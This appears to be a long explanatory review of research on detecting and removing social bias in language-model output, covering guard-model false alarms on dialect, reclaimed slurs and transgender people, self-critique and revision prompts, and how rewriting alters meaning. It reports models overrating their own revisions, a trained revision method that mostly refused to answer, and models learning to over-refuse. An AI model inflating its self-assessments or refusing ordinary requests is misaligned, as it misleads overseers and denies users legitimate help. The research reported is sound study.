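If 2% of texts are biased, a pipeline that discards every flagged text would lose more than five fair texts for each biased one it removes. A team should therefore test its detector on texts in which bias is about as rare as in the team's own output, and look at missed cases and false alarms separately.

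Even a careful test is limited because people disagree about individual texts. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), human raters had trouble scoring single answers consistently, although a model's scores followed the overall trend of the human scores. A detector may therefore be more reliable for comparing averages than for deciding whether to send a particular letter.

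### Typical errors

Detectors often miss biased text that contains no loaded words. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the biased edits models recognised most easily tended to contain a highly subjective word, such as "brilliant", while the hardest ones did not. The remark about Elena's two small children has no such word either.

Loaded words also cause false alarms when a text quotes someone else. Models in the same study flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and GPT-4's explanation was that the edit stated an opinion as fact. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how systems classify replies that repeat a hateful claim to reject it. GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of these replies as hate speech, GPT-3.5 Turbo 11.1% and Perspective API's toxicity score 20%. Prompts that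 taught the difference between using a phrase and mentioning it reduced the errors. Kuo and colleagues deliberately treated biased quotations as bias to be removed, because they assumed their tool is for people sensitive to all biased language. That choice would not suit a history lesson or a report of harassment.

False alarms about dialect and identity affect some groups more than others. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review 2019 research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, an older toxicity model still widely used, rated text in this dialect 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

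Newer detectors have similar trouble with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective API on 300 posts that community members had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with the labels (kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly every system agreed with the labels less often than expected by chance. WildGuard, a safety model, flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers designed it for chatbot requests rather than posts.

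About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, a Google safety model, that reclaimed language is allowed, it flagged fewer reclaimed posts but also rated derogatory ones as less likely to be harmful, so it had not become better at telling the two apart.

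### Whose texts the filter removes

When a pipeline discards flagged texts, false alarms about certain groups make those groups less visible. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, measured this on sentences from web pages that mention people's gender or origin. They tested four filters that developers use to clean training data and three guard models, which check what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. These are the results for the guard models:

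| Share of sentences flagged | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Llama Guard also flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. One of the training-data filters flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences. The source pages may partly explain Llama Guard's high rate.

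All these rates are higher than they would be for ordinary text, because the comparison used only sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged. For Qwen3Guard, the researchers also counted the label "controversial" as a flag. The sentences were not matched pairs, so those about women may have contained more sexual content than those about men. People probably wrote most of the text, so this is indirect evidence about filtering a model's own output.

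Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures probably overstate the usual error rate. For example, the students would have kept a sentence that automated systems flagged from a review that named an African-American drag queen among the most compelling characters.

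Guard models as recent as 2025, such as Qwen3Guard, still make these errors. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, tested five open systems, including two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. These audits did not include the leading general models of late 2026, which may do better.

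### Why filtering can miss or create set-level bias

A filter that checks one text at a time would pass the letters for Kelly and Joseph, and so would a human reviewer. If a thousand pairs of letters follow the same pattern and the filter flags none of them, filtering leaves the gap unchanged.

Uneven false alarms can also create a new gap in how often groups appear. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories for a school reader, and 100 of them have a transgender character. If the filter discards stories at the rates at which Qwen3Guard flagged sentences, about 32 of these 100 stories and 508 of the other 900 remain. The share of stories with a transgender character falls from 10% to 6%, even if every remaining story is fair.

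Choosing the least biased of several candidates can have a larger effect, even if the detector never flags anything. Suppose one in five stories about a family features two mothers, and the detector always scores these stories slightly worse than the others. If the system writes five stories each time and keeps the best-scoring one, it keeps a story with two mothers only when all five feature two mothers. Their share falls from 20% to 0.03% (0.2⁵).

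An editor who reads only the chosen stories could not notice this. The team can find it by counting how often each group appears before and after filtering, and by testing the detector on matched pairs, as Rickman did with the sentiment tools. If the scores differ within the pairs, the team could send flagged texts for rewriting instead of discarding them. That would at least keep the stories in the collection, provided the rewriting does not remove the characters.

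## Letting a model rewrite its own text

When a detector flags the remark about Elena's two small children, a model rewrites the letter so her manager doesn't have to discard it. The rewriting prompt can be a single sentence or a long procedure, and the feedback can come from the model that wrote the letter or from another model. Depending on these choices, revision can remove bias, change nothing or make the text worse.

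### From a plain request to a guided revision

The simplest procedure is to send the text back to the model with a general instruction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN DEBIAS*, used "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Unlike a fairness instruction given at the start, this one comes after the model has written an answer it can revise. But it doesn't identify the problem, so the model may change a fair sentence and leave the remark about the children.

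In the critique-then-revise procedure, the model describes what is wrong with a text before rewriting it. The prompt in *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the user's question and an earlier answer. The model has to criticise that answer for stereotypes, plan a fair version and then write it, while keeping it helpful and logical. For Elena's letter, the critique might point out that "although" presents motherhood as a handicap. Her manager could then check whether the new version fixes that and changes nothing else.

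An older method takes the diagnosis away from the language model. Ebrahimi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AXOLOTL*, converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two of them point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The method has three steps:

1. Find the bias. The system looks for the demographic group most similar to the text, and then for the most similar word on a list of unpleasant words for that group. Both similarities must exceed a threshold.
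2. Choose a replacement trait. From a list of pleasant words, the system picks one that should cancel the unpleasant word. Ideally, adding its embedding to that of the text gives a sum with no similarity to the unpleasant word.
3. Rewrite. The model receives both words and replaces the unpleasant trait with the pleasant one.

In the researchers' example, "The CEO went to the tailor because he needed a suit", the system finds an orientation towards men, identifies "manpower" as the problem and suggests "equality" as the remedy. Neither word has much to do with buying a suit. A replacement chosen this way could also give Elena a trait that her manager never mentioned.

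Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models filled in a missing pronoun in sentences about occupations. After the rewriting step, the smallest Llama 2 model's use of male pronouns fell from 88.4% to 7.0% of cases, and its use of "they" rose from 3.2% to 82.3%. In another test, StereoSet, models choose between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences, and a score of 50 means no preference. GPT-3.5's score for race fell from 41.0 to 37.3. The researchers counted every fall as a success, but this one took the model further from neutral.

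A system can also rewrite only the sentences that a classifier flags. Wan and Chang proposed this method for language agency. Their classifier flags communal sentences, and a model rewrites them in more agentic terms. They report that this worked better and more reliably than fairness instructions. The method also leaves the facts in the other sentences unchanged.

Selective rewriting can narrow a gap without using any information about gender. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the sentences in men's letters and 50% of those in women's letters are agentic, and that the model converts four out of five communal sentences. The shares rise to 92% and 90%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. However, everyone's letter loses most of its warmth. If the classifier that selects the sentences also grades the result, the grades will not reveal its mistakes. Selective rewriting also misses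 omissions, such as a failure to mention Elena's experience of leading a team, because there is no sentence to flag.

### Revision with methods from psychology

In September 2026, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Each one becomes a three-step instruction:

| Exercise | What the model has to do |
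|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Recognise the stereotype, explain why it may be wrong, replace it with a fairer statement |
| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Recognise the stereotype, imagine someone who contradicts it, add details about that person |
| Individuation | Focus on the person instead of the group, gather details about them, adjust the judgment |
| Perspective taking | Adopt the person's viewpoint, imagine their experience, use it in the answer |
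| Positive contact | Recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it, use it to challenge the stereotype |

The model first answers as usual. A second prompt repeats the question and the first answer, adds the steps of one exercise, and asks for an unbiased revision. Individuation seems the best fit for a reference letter because it directs the model back to what the manager said about Elena. Positive contact is riskier because a language model has no past colleagues to recall, so it has to invent one, and that invention could end up in the letter.

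Raj and colleagues compared their methods with eleven others on five bias benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B. The two versions of guided revision, with and without extra training, had the best two average ranks for every model, but guided revision roughly doubled the time per answer. On the smallest model, the five exercises worked about equally well, so the benefit may come more from reviewing the first answer in a structured way than from any particular psychological idea.

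The ranks are based on distance from a neutral score, regardless of direction, so they hide some overshooting. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet both compare stereotypical sentences with counter-stereotypical ones, and a score of 50 is neutral. Guided revision without extra training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 65.2 to 45.8 on CrowS-Pairs and from 58.3 to 45.1 on StereoSet. The other two models' scores also fell below 50 on both tests. All six scores ended closer to neutral than they started, but the models now leaned towards the counter-stereotypical sentences.

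### Who should write the critique

In *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) looked separately at the instruction, the response and the feedback. The instruction asks for an answer without stereotypes. The response includes the model's reasoning so that a critic can examine it. The feedback scores the reasoning 0 or 1 on each of three criteria: coherence, comprehensiveness and objectivity. The model revises its response until it gets a perfect score or has made three revisions.

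The test used 2,118 ambiguous questions from the BBQ benchmark, for which "unknown" is always the right answer. It therefore did not directly measure bias in free text, and a model that answered "unknown" to every question would score 100%.

Even without revision, the instruction raised accuracy from 47.7% to 65.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 83.3% to 91.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Written reasoning on its own lowered accuracy to 45.4% for GPT-3.5 and 77.9% for GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning may still help the critic, but the researchers did not test revision without it.

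The feedback made the largest difference. These are the accuracies without the fairness instruction, with one column for each model that wrote the answers:

| Source of the feedback | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer with reasoning) | 45.4% | 77.9% | 82.4% |
| Same model, same conversation | 52.7% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| GPT-3.5 in a separate conversation | 58.4% | 80.6% | 84.2% |
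| GPT-4o-mini in a separate conversation | 86.2% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3 70B in a separate conversation | 92.6% | 94.8% | 93.6% |

Every model did better with feedback from a fresh copy of itself than with feedback it gave in the same conversation as its answer. In one question, a Hindu person and a Mormon person tour a farm, and the model has to say who was looking for an animal to sacrifice. GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu person and then scored its own reasoning three out of three. A separate copy scored the same reasoning zero because nothing in the scene indicates what either person wanted.

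The critic mainly needs to catch biased answers, because revision ends if a biased answer gets a perfect score. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers in the same conversation, it caught 18% of the wrong ones. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 caught 41%, and Llama 3 caught 91%. GPT-3.5 corrected 88% of the wrong answers that Llama 3 flagged, so even a weak model can use good feedback.

A second model is therefore most useful when it is a better judge than the writer. Llama 3's feedback raised GPT-3.5's score by 47 points, but it improved GPT-4o-mini's only slightly more than feedback from a fresh copy of GPT-4o-mini did. Revision may not help if the critic is poor. With feedback from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.6%, less than the 83.3% it scored when it answered without reasoning or revision.

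Revision is also worth using only if it does better than a good first instruction, which takes fewer steps. With the fairness instruction, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.1% in a single step. Adding reasoning and feedback within the same conversation raised the score to 92.2% but took up to six more steps.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, offer a mathematical reason why the critic matters so much. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in a simplified task. It receives earlier attempts at a numerical answer, each with a score, and has to produce a better one. They proved that a transformer can do this by taking a step of the following form, shown here for two attempts:

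change in answer = step size × weight × (better-scored attempt − worse-scored attempt)

The weight is larger when the current answer is close to the worse-scored attempt. If the critic swaps the two scores, the answer moves in the wrong direction. The proof shows that a transformer can work like this, but not that commercial models do. Still, when the researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter chatbots on social bias, more accurate self-checking correlated with better final answers.

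### When a model approves of its own revisions

Repeating the process may not help if the model gives its text higher and higher scores while the text isn't improving. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this overrating as the average difference between a model's score for its own text and the true score. They tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, on translation, writing with required words, and mathematics, none of which concerned social bias.

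In each round, the model criticised its text and revised it, and the system kept the revision only if the model gave it a higher score. Translations could score from −25 to 0, where 0 was perfect. A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from before the first round and after the tenth. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at first and 14.6 by the end, Gemini by 9.6 and then 17.6, and GPT-3.5 by 19.6 and then 21.9. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement for any of the three models.

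In one example, GPT-4 mistranslated a sentence about mice that had recovered from diabetes, saying they had developed it. Over two revisions, it changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated". The score it gave its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

The rule for keeping revisions may explain part of this growth. If the scores contain random errors, a system that always keeps the higher-scoring version will tend to keep overrated versions, even when the judge has no preference for its own work. A pipeline that rewrites a letter until the model finds no more bias has the same weakness.

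Xu and colleagues propose larger models and accurate outside feedback as remedies. Anantaprayoon and colleagues' results support outside feedback, and suggest that a fresh conversation provides some of the benefit even without it. The evidence for larger or stronger models is less clear. GPT-4 overrated its translations much less than GPT-3.5 did, but its overrating grew more over the ten rounds, perhaps because GPT-3.5's ratings were already near the top of the scale.

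The six models date from 2023 and early 2024, and those in the later BBQ experiment are from 2024 or earlier, so neither experiment can establish whether the preference still grows in the leading models of late 2026. A team doesn't need to know this if it has another model or a person decide when to stop rewriting.

### Noticing a stereotype without correcting it

Feng and colleagues tested whether a model can correct itself in the middle of an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers planted one biased step in the reasoning and let the model continue. In their example, the candidates for chief executive are Alex, an "ambitious" man, and Taylor, a "supportive" woman. They planted the claim that the role requires dominance. Without correction, the model calls Alex more fit for leadership and suggests that Taylor would make a better secretary.

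The researchers counted words such as "wait" and "but" as signs that the model was reconsidering. These words appeared in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, and in those cases the model usually still reached the biased conclusion. The count is a rough measure, because "but" can introduce another argument for Alex as easily as a doubt.

Their explanation is that a model chooses each word to fit the words before it, so a biased beginning makes a biased continuation more likely. If so, including the biased draft in the prompt could make the new version biased too. It might then be safer to have the model write Elena's letter again from the manager's notes.

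Planting a step makes this look more common than it is in ordinary use. Without a planted step, Qwen3 8B answered 89 of 1,000 BBQ questions wrongly, and only about 26 of those answers (29%) contained stereotyped reasoning.

The researchers also had models criticise and revise complete answers. They averaged the scores from eight benchmarks, six for fairness and two for general ability. The average fell for all four untrained models, by 6.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 6.7 for a small DeepSeek model, 9.5 for Llama 3.1 8B (from 52.3 to 42.8) and 13.5 for Qwen3 8B.

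These losses don't directly measure added bias. All eight benchmarks have fixed answers, and part of Llama's decline came from mathematics, where it lost 14.6 points. On a yes-or-no question about whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, its accuracy fell from 21.6% to 6.9%. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of the answers were probably unusable rather than biased. The revision prompt demanded a strict format, and the scoring program could misread answers. In one of the researchers' own examples, a model correctly worked out 35, but the program recorded 7 from the words "7th grade".

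### Training a model to revise

Self-Debias, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, trains a model to correct itself in three stages. The main version uses Qwen3 8B.

In the first stage, the model learns from 10,000 BBQ questions, each paired with a biased answer from the untrained model and fair reasoning written by GPT-4o. It practises both writing the fair answer directly and rewriting the biased answer as the fair one.

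In the second stage, the researchers cut the reasoning at a random point and train the model to prefer a fair continuation to a biased one. This leaves the sound beginning alone. For each example, they calculate a margin:

margin = 0.1 × [log(new ÷ old probability of the fair continuation) − log(new ÷ old probability of the biased one)]

A positive margin means that training has shifted probability towards the fair continuation. A model could raise the average margin by improving only on easy examples, so the training also rewards evenness:

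evenness = (sum of margins)² ÷ (number of examples × sum of squared margins)

For two examples with margins of 1 and 1, evenness is 4 ÷ (2 × 2) = 1. With margins of 2 and 0, the average margin is the same, but evenness falls to 4 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.5.

In the third stage, the model answers 5,000 unlabeled questions and revises each answer three times. The researchers keep the last version for training only if all three revisions reach the same conclusion. This removes unstable answers, but it can miss a mistake that the model repeats in every revision.

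After training, Qwen3's average on the eight benchmarks rose from 77.5 to 81.7, and to 82.1 when it also revised its answers. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from better first answers. The main effect of training on revision was to stop it from making answers worse.

A control experiment supports this by showing that teaching a model to write fair answers does not automatically teach it to revise. The researchers trained another version on the same fair answers but left out the examples of correction. It averaged 78.3 when it answered directly and 44.2 when it had to revise, a loss of 34.1 points and much worse than the untrained model.

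Feng and colleagues report a much larger gain for Llama 3.1 8B, from 52.3 to 81.5, but this result is not reliable. They list 64 scores for the trained versions of Llama, and 56 of them match the corresponding Qwen3 scores to the decimal place. Two different models are unlikely to produce that many identical scores, so the table probably repeats Qwen3's by mistake. The 9.5-point loss is for the untrained Llama, whose scores do not have this problem.

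In work from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to find the parts of a model that make such corrections possible. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they switched off small units in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. They looked for units whose effect was similar across all fair answers and across all biased ones, but different between the two groups.

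These units made up less than 2% of the parameters. Switching them off lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions from 76.4% to 2.7%, while switching off a random set with a similar layout lowered it only to 68.5%. Across the three models, switching them off also reduced performance on other tasks by about a third, so the units are not used only for fairness.

Training only these units raised Llama 3.1's accuracy to 98.2%, with no fairness instruction in the prompt. Half of the training questions had a clear answer in the text. In an earlier attempt without such questions, the models had learned to refuse too often.

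### Why revision helps in one test and harms in another

Three of the studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between models cannot explain their conflicting results. The "reminder" is the single sentence that Zhang and colleagues used, the "critique" is the longer prompt from Feng and colleagues, and "guided revision" is the method of Raj and colleagues without extra training:

| Procedure | Test | Before → after | Change |
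|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Ambiguous BBQ, accuracy | 76.4 → 88.0 | Better |
| Reminder | SALAD (free text), fairness score | 91.9 → 91.9 | None |
| Critique | BBQ, accuracy | 69.8 → 50.2 | Worse |
| Critique | UnQover, accuracy | 33.5 → 57.8 | Better |
| Guided revision | Ambiguous BBQ, bias score (0 is ideal) | 7.4 → 2.3 | Better |
| Guided revision | Free text, negative continuations | 10.7% → 10.3% | None detectable |

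The critique raised scores on UnQover but lowered them on BBQ. UnQover's questions cannot be answered from the text, so "unknown" is the right choice. Some of the BBQ questions that Feng and colleagues used have a definite answer. If revision simply makes a model more cautious, the model will score better on UnQover and on ambiguous BBQ questions, and worse on questions it should have answered. Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern, rising from 93.9 to 97.0 on UnQover and falling from 90.6 to 63.7 on BBQ. The other two models declined on both tests, so caution is only part of the explanation.

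The quality of the feedback and the model's training also matter. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B improved with their own feedback, but only on ambiguous questions. The four models that did worse with the critique all had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and no training in revision.

A procedure that usually helps can sometimes lower accuracy. The reminder raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions from 70.9% to 73.3%. But when Zhang and colleagues added jailbreak text, which tries to make a model ignore its safeguards, the reminder lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 39.5%.

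A team planning to use revision should therefore test it on fair texts as well as biased ones, because if every test letter contains a stereotype, a model that changes every letter it is given will appear to work.

### What changes in free text

Most of these results come from benchmarks with fixed answers, and the few tests on free text are less encouraging. On SALAD, where another model judges whether open-ended answers are fair, the reminder had almost no effect on either Llama model and raised Mistral's score by one point. All three models started above 90, which left little room for improvement.

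Ebrahimi and colleagues had models continue sentences from Wikipedia and used a classifier to rate how the text portrayed people. For Llama 2 70B, rewriting halved the share of negative portrayals in texts related to gender, from 5.6% to 2.8%. The share of positive portrayals also fell, from 82.8% to 67.6%. Much of the change was therefore a shift from positive to neutral, which might be unwelcome in a reference letter.

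Raj and colleagues collected 6,000 continuations per method from Llama 3.1 8B, for openings such as "The woman was thought of as" and "The man started working as". Guided revision barely changed the overall share of negative continuations. The share fell from 20.9% to 13.1% for openings about how others regard a person, but rose from 0.5% to 7.5% for openings about work.

The effect of revision also differed by group. In the openings about regard, negative continuations fell from 34.2% to 8.0% for Black people but rose from 3.4% to 10.2% for women and from 6.0% to 13.0% for men. The average difference between paired groups shrank from 8.9 to 3.3 points, but only because the gap between Black and White people fell from 22.4 to 4.8 points. The gaps between women and men and between gay and straight people widened slightly. Revision seems to have helped where the first draft was often hostile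 and made the text worse where the first draft was mostly fine. This supports rewriting only flagged texts, provided the detector is good enough.

In a smaller test, GPT-5.5 rated 50 continuations per method for harm (0 to 6) and for refusal or evasion (0 to 2). Guided revision lowered the harm score from 0.96 to 0.76. Adding training lowered it to 0.10, and this combination also had the best average rank on the benchmarks for the same model. But its refusal score was 1.94 out of 2, so it had avoided harm mostly by not giving a proper answer, and a manager who used it for Elena's letter might not get a letter.

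## What rewriting changes besides the bias

A rewriting model can change any part of a letter, including sentences that were fine. When it removed the remark about Elena's children, for example, it also called her "reliable", a word not in the draft. Researchers who compare texts before and after rewriting often find such extra changes. Most of them studied text written by people, so their results are only indirect evidence about a model that rewrites its own drafts.

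### How GPT-4 and Wikipedia editors correct the same sentences

Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, and editors often cite this policy when they correct a biased sentence. Ashkinaze and colleagues used sentences from before and after these corrections to compare the editors with models from the GPT-4 era. The policy covers stereotypes, praise, loaded words and opinions stated as facts, so the study is about more than social bias.

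In a detection test on 300 edits, the models averaged 58% accuracy, not much better than guessing. Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the edits biased, while Mistral Medium too often labeled them neutral. If a detector flags too many sentences, the rewriting model will change many that needed no correction.

In the second test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased edits in four ways, which produced 800 rewrites. It either rewrote the sentence directly or criticised it first, and half of the prompts had an extra instruction to change as few words as possible. The researchers then compared the words GPT-4 removed with the words the Wikipedia editor had removed:

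precision = words that both removed ÷ all words the model removed

recall = words that both removed ÷ all words the editor removed

In an invented example, the original sentence is "Surprisingly for a young mother, Elena quickly fixed the difficult fault." An editor removes "surprisingly", "young" and "mother", not counting common words such as "for" and "a". The model returns "As a mother, Elena promptly resolved the fault", so it has removed "surprisingly", "young", "quickly", "fixed" and "difficult". Two of its five removals match the editor's three, so precision is 0.40 and recall is 0.67. Precision is low partly because the model removed "difficult", which denies Elena credit for a difficult repair. Recall is imperfect because the model kept "mother", which leaves a pointless remark about motherhood in the letter.

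GPT-4's average recall was 0.79 and its average precision was 0.37. It removed most of the words that the editors removed, but most of the words it removed were ones the editors had kept.

| How GPT-4 rewrote the sentence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Directly, with the extra instruction | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| After a critique | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| After a critique, with the extra instruction | 0.36 | 0.82 |

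Telling the model to change as few words as possible raised precision and lowered recall in both cases. Asking for a critique had the opposite effect. A team can therefore choose a prompt based on which error it prefers, but none of these prompts avoided both.

GPT-4 changed 13.9 words per edit on average, compared with 3.8 for the editors. It added more words than it removed (8.0 against 5.8), while the editors removed more than they added (2.4 against 1.4). One sentence stated that "unfortunately" few people on Java still use a certain language because they think it is out of date. The Wikipedia editor changed only the word "unfortunately". After a critique, GPT-4 also replaced the reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences", which is vaguer and no longer mentions what the speakers think.

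### Better rewrites or better polish

The editors' corrections are an imperfect standard because each came from one person, who may have missed something. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore asked 147 Americans, recruited online, to compare the editors' versions with GPT-4's without knowing who had written them. Participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. They chose it as more fluent 65% of the time when GPT-4 had rewritten the text directly and 57% of the time when it had written a critique first.

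One explanation is that GPT-4's versions really were more neutral. In a sentence about a herbal medicine clinic, the editor changed "can treat" to the more certain "treats", while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". GPT-4 also removed the word "gimmick" from another sentence, where the editor had left it in.

Alternatively, people may have mistaken polished writing for neutral writing. GPT-4 also corrected grammar and style, and the participants were ordinary readers with a few minutes of training in the policy. The models' poor results in the detection test also make it less likely that GPT-4 understood the policy better than the editors did.

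Comparing the two methods suggests that fluency explains only part of GPT-4's lead in neutrality. When GPT-4 wrote a critique first, its lead in fluency was much smaller, but its lead in neutrality was almost the same (69% instead of 70%). If people had simply chosen the more fluent sentence, both leads should have shrunk. However, the critique also led GPT-4 to remove more of the words that the editors had removed, which may have made up for the lost fluency.

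Polishing can also make a text less hostile when nobody has asked for that. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave four small open models messages written by people, with the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." A classifier rated how toxic each message was before and after polishing. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rating fell from 0.33 to 0.04 for a mildly dismissive comment and from 0.93 to 0.01 for an openly hostile one.

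Chen and Chen then trained a new classifier on polished messages to test whether the hostility remained in a subtler form. It recovered only 39% of what the first classifier had lost, which means much of the hostile wording had disappeared altogether. A team that scores letters with a detector before and after rewriting could therefore credit its debiasing prompt with an effect that polishing alone would have had. To separate the two effects, the team can have a model polish the letters without debiasing them and ask raters to compare those versions with the debiased ones.

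### Why traces of a removed attribute survive

A rewritten text can look neutral to a reader and still contain statistical traces of what the model removed. The sentence "I sent the camera back after a week" contains no word of praise or blame, but the reviewer was probably disappointed. Hiding this would require deleting a fact. Gender can leave similar traces in a letter, through the achievements it mentions and their order.

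Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, tested this on 2,000 Amazon reviews. The task was to hide whether a review was positive or negative while keeping everything else. In the most effective procedure, the model listed the parts of the review that revealed the sentiment and then rewrote the review without them. Three people followed the same two steps on 152 reviews. The researchers trained a new classifier on each set of rewritten reviews and tested how often it could still guess the sentiment and the type of product:

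| Version of the reviews | Sentiment guessed correctly | Product type guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase only | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4, list and rewrite | 75.7% | 94.5% |
| Mistral 7B, list and rewrite | 84.1% | 95.3% |
| People, list and rewrite | 80.0% | 84.2% |

About half of the reviews were positive, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-4's best rewrites removed only a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. The result for human rewrites has a margin of error of more than 14 points, too wide to show whether people did better or worse than GPT-4. The researchers conclude that sentiment and content may be hard to separate in such texts. They also removed the sentiment from the reviews' embeddings, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.4%. But this method does not produce readable text, and the altered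 embeddings may not correspond to any real text.

Sentiment is harder to remove than a name or an address because it runs through a whole review. Gendered language in reference letters is probably closer to sentiment, since Alexander and colleagues could still predict applicants' gender better than chance after removing the words that most revealed it. Remaining signs of gender are not always harmful, because a classifier may rely on patterns that mean nothing to people. To check for these signs, a team should train a new classifier on the rewritten letters, since the original one may fail only because the style has changed.

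Soundararajan and Delany (2025), in *GenWriter*, took a different approach with biographies of nurses and surgeons. Names and pronouns stayed in place, and the method targeted only the subtler cues in the wording. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o turns sentences from 500 other biographies into templates, with placeholders such as "[University]" instead of specific facts.
2. For each sentence in a woman's biography, the system finds the most similar template from a man's biography, and the other way round. If none is similar enough, the sentence stays as it is.
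3. GPT-4o fills the templates with facts from the original biography and leaves a placeholder wherever a fact is missing.

To measure the effect, Soundararajan and Delany trained classifiers to guess whether a biography was about a nurse or a surgeon. With the original biographies as training data, the classifier recognised female nurses more often than male nurses and male surgeons more often than female surgeons:

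| Training data | Gender gap, nurses | Gender gap, surgeons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 0.09 | 0.08 | 89.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o alone | 0.05 | 0.07 | 85.1% |
| Rewritten with GenWriter | 0.01 | 0.03 | 89.2% |

GenWriter reduced the gap by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons, with almost no loss of accuracy. These percentages are approximate because they come from rounded gaps and from classifiers trained on only 300 biographies. The test shows only that a classifier trained on the new biographies treats men and women more equally. It did not measure whether a classifier could still guess a person's gender from the rewritten wording, which is what the Amazon study measured for sentiment.

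### Lost facts and changed meaning

Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, had two news editors grade rewrites of 50 biased sentences from American news. Three of the models were chatbots. The other was T5, an older model that the researchers had trained on Wikipedia editors' corrections. These are the shares of rewrites that received the top grade:

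| Editors' judgment | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 84% | 62% | 86% | 34% |
| All facts still present | 38% | 24% | 16% | 78% |
| Meaning preserved | 32% | 26% | 26% | 82% |
| Grammatically correct | 98% | 88% | 90% | 46% |
| Author's style unharmed | 2% | 8% | 10% | 78% |

The chatbots removed more bias but usually lost or altered something else. One original sentence reported that most state and local officials had "blind-sided" the Trump administration by agreeing to take refugees. GPT-4 wrote that they had chosen to accept refugees, which leaves out the administration's surprise. These models are now old, and the researchers asked them to keep the meaning but did not explicitly ask them to keep every fact.

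Newer models can still change the meaning of a text when asked only to correct its grammar. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku edit 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student argued that America was not ready for such cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the student's conclusion. The edited sentence is fluent, and a reviewer reading quickly could miss that it contradicts itself.

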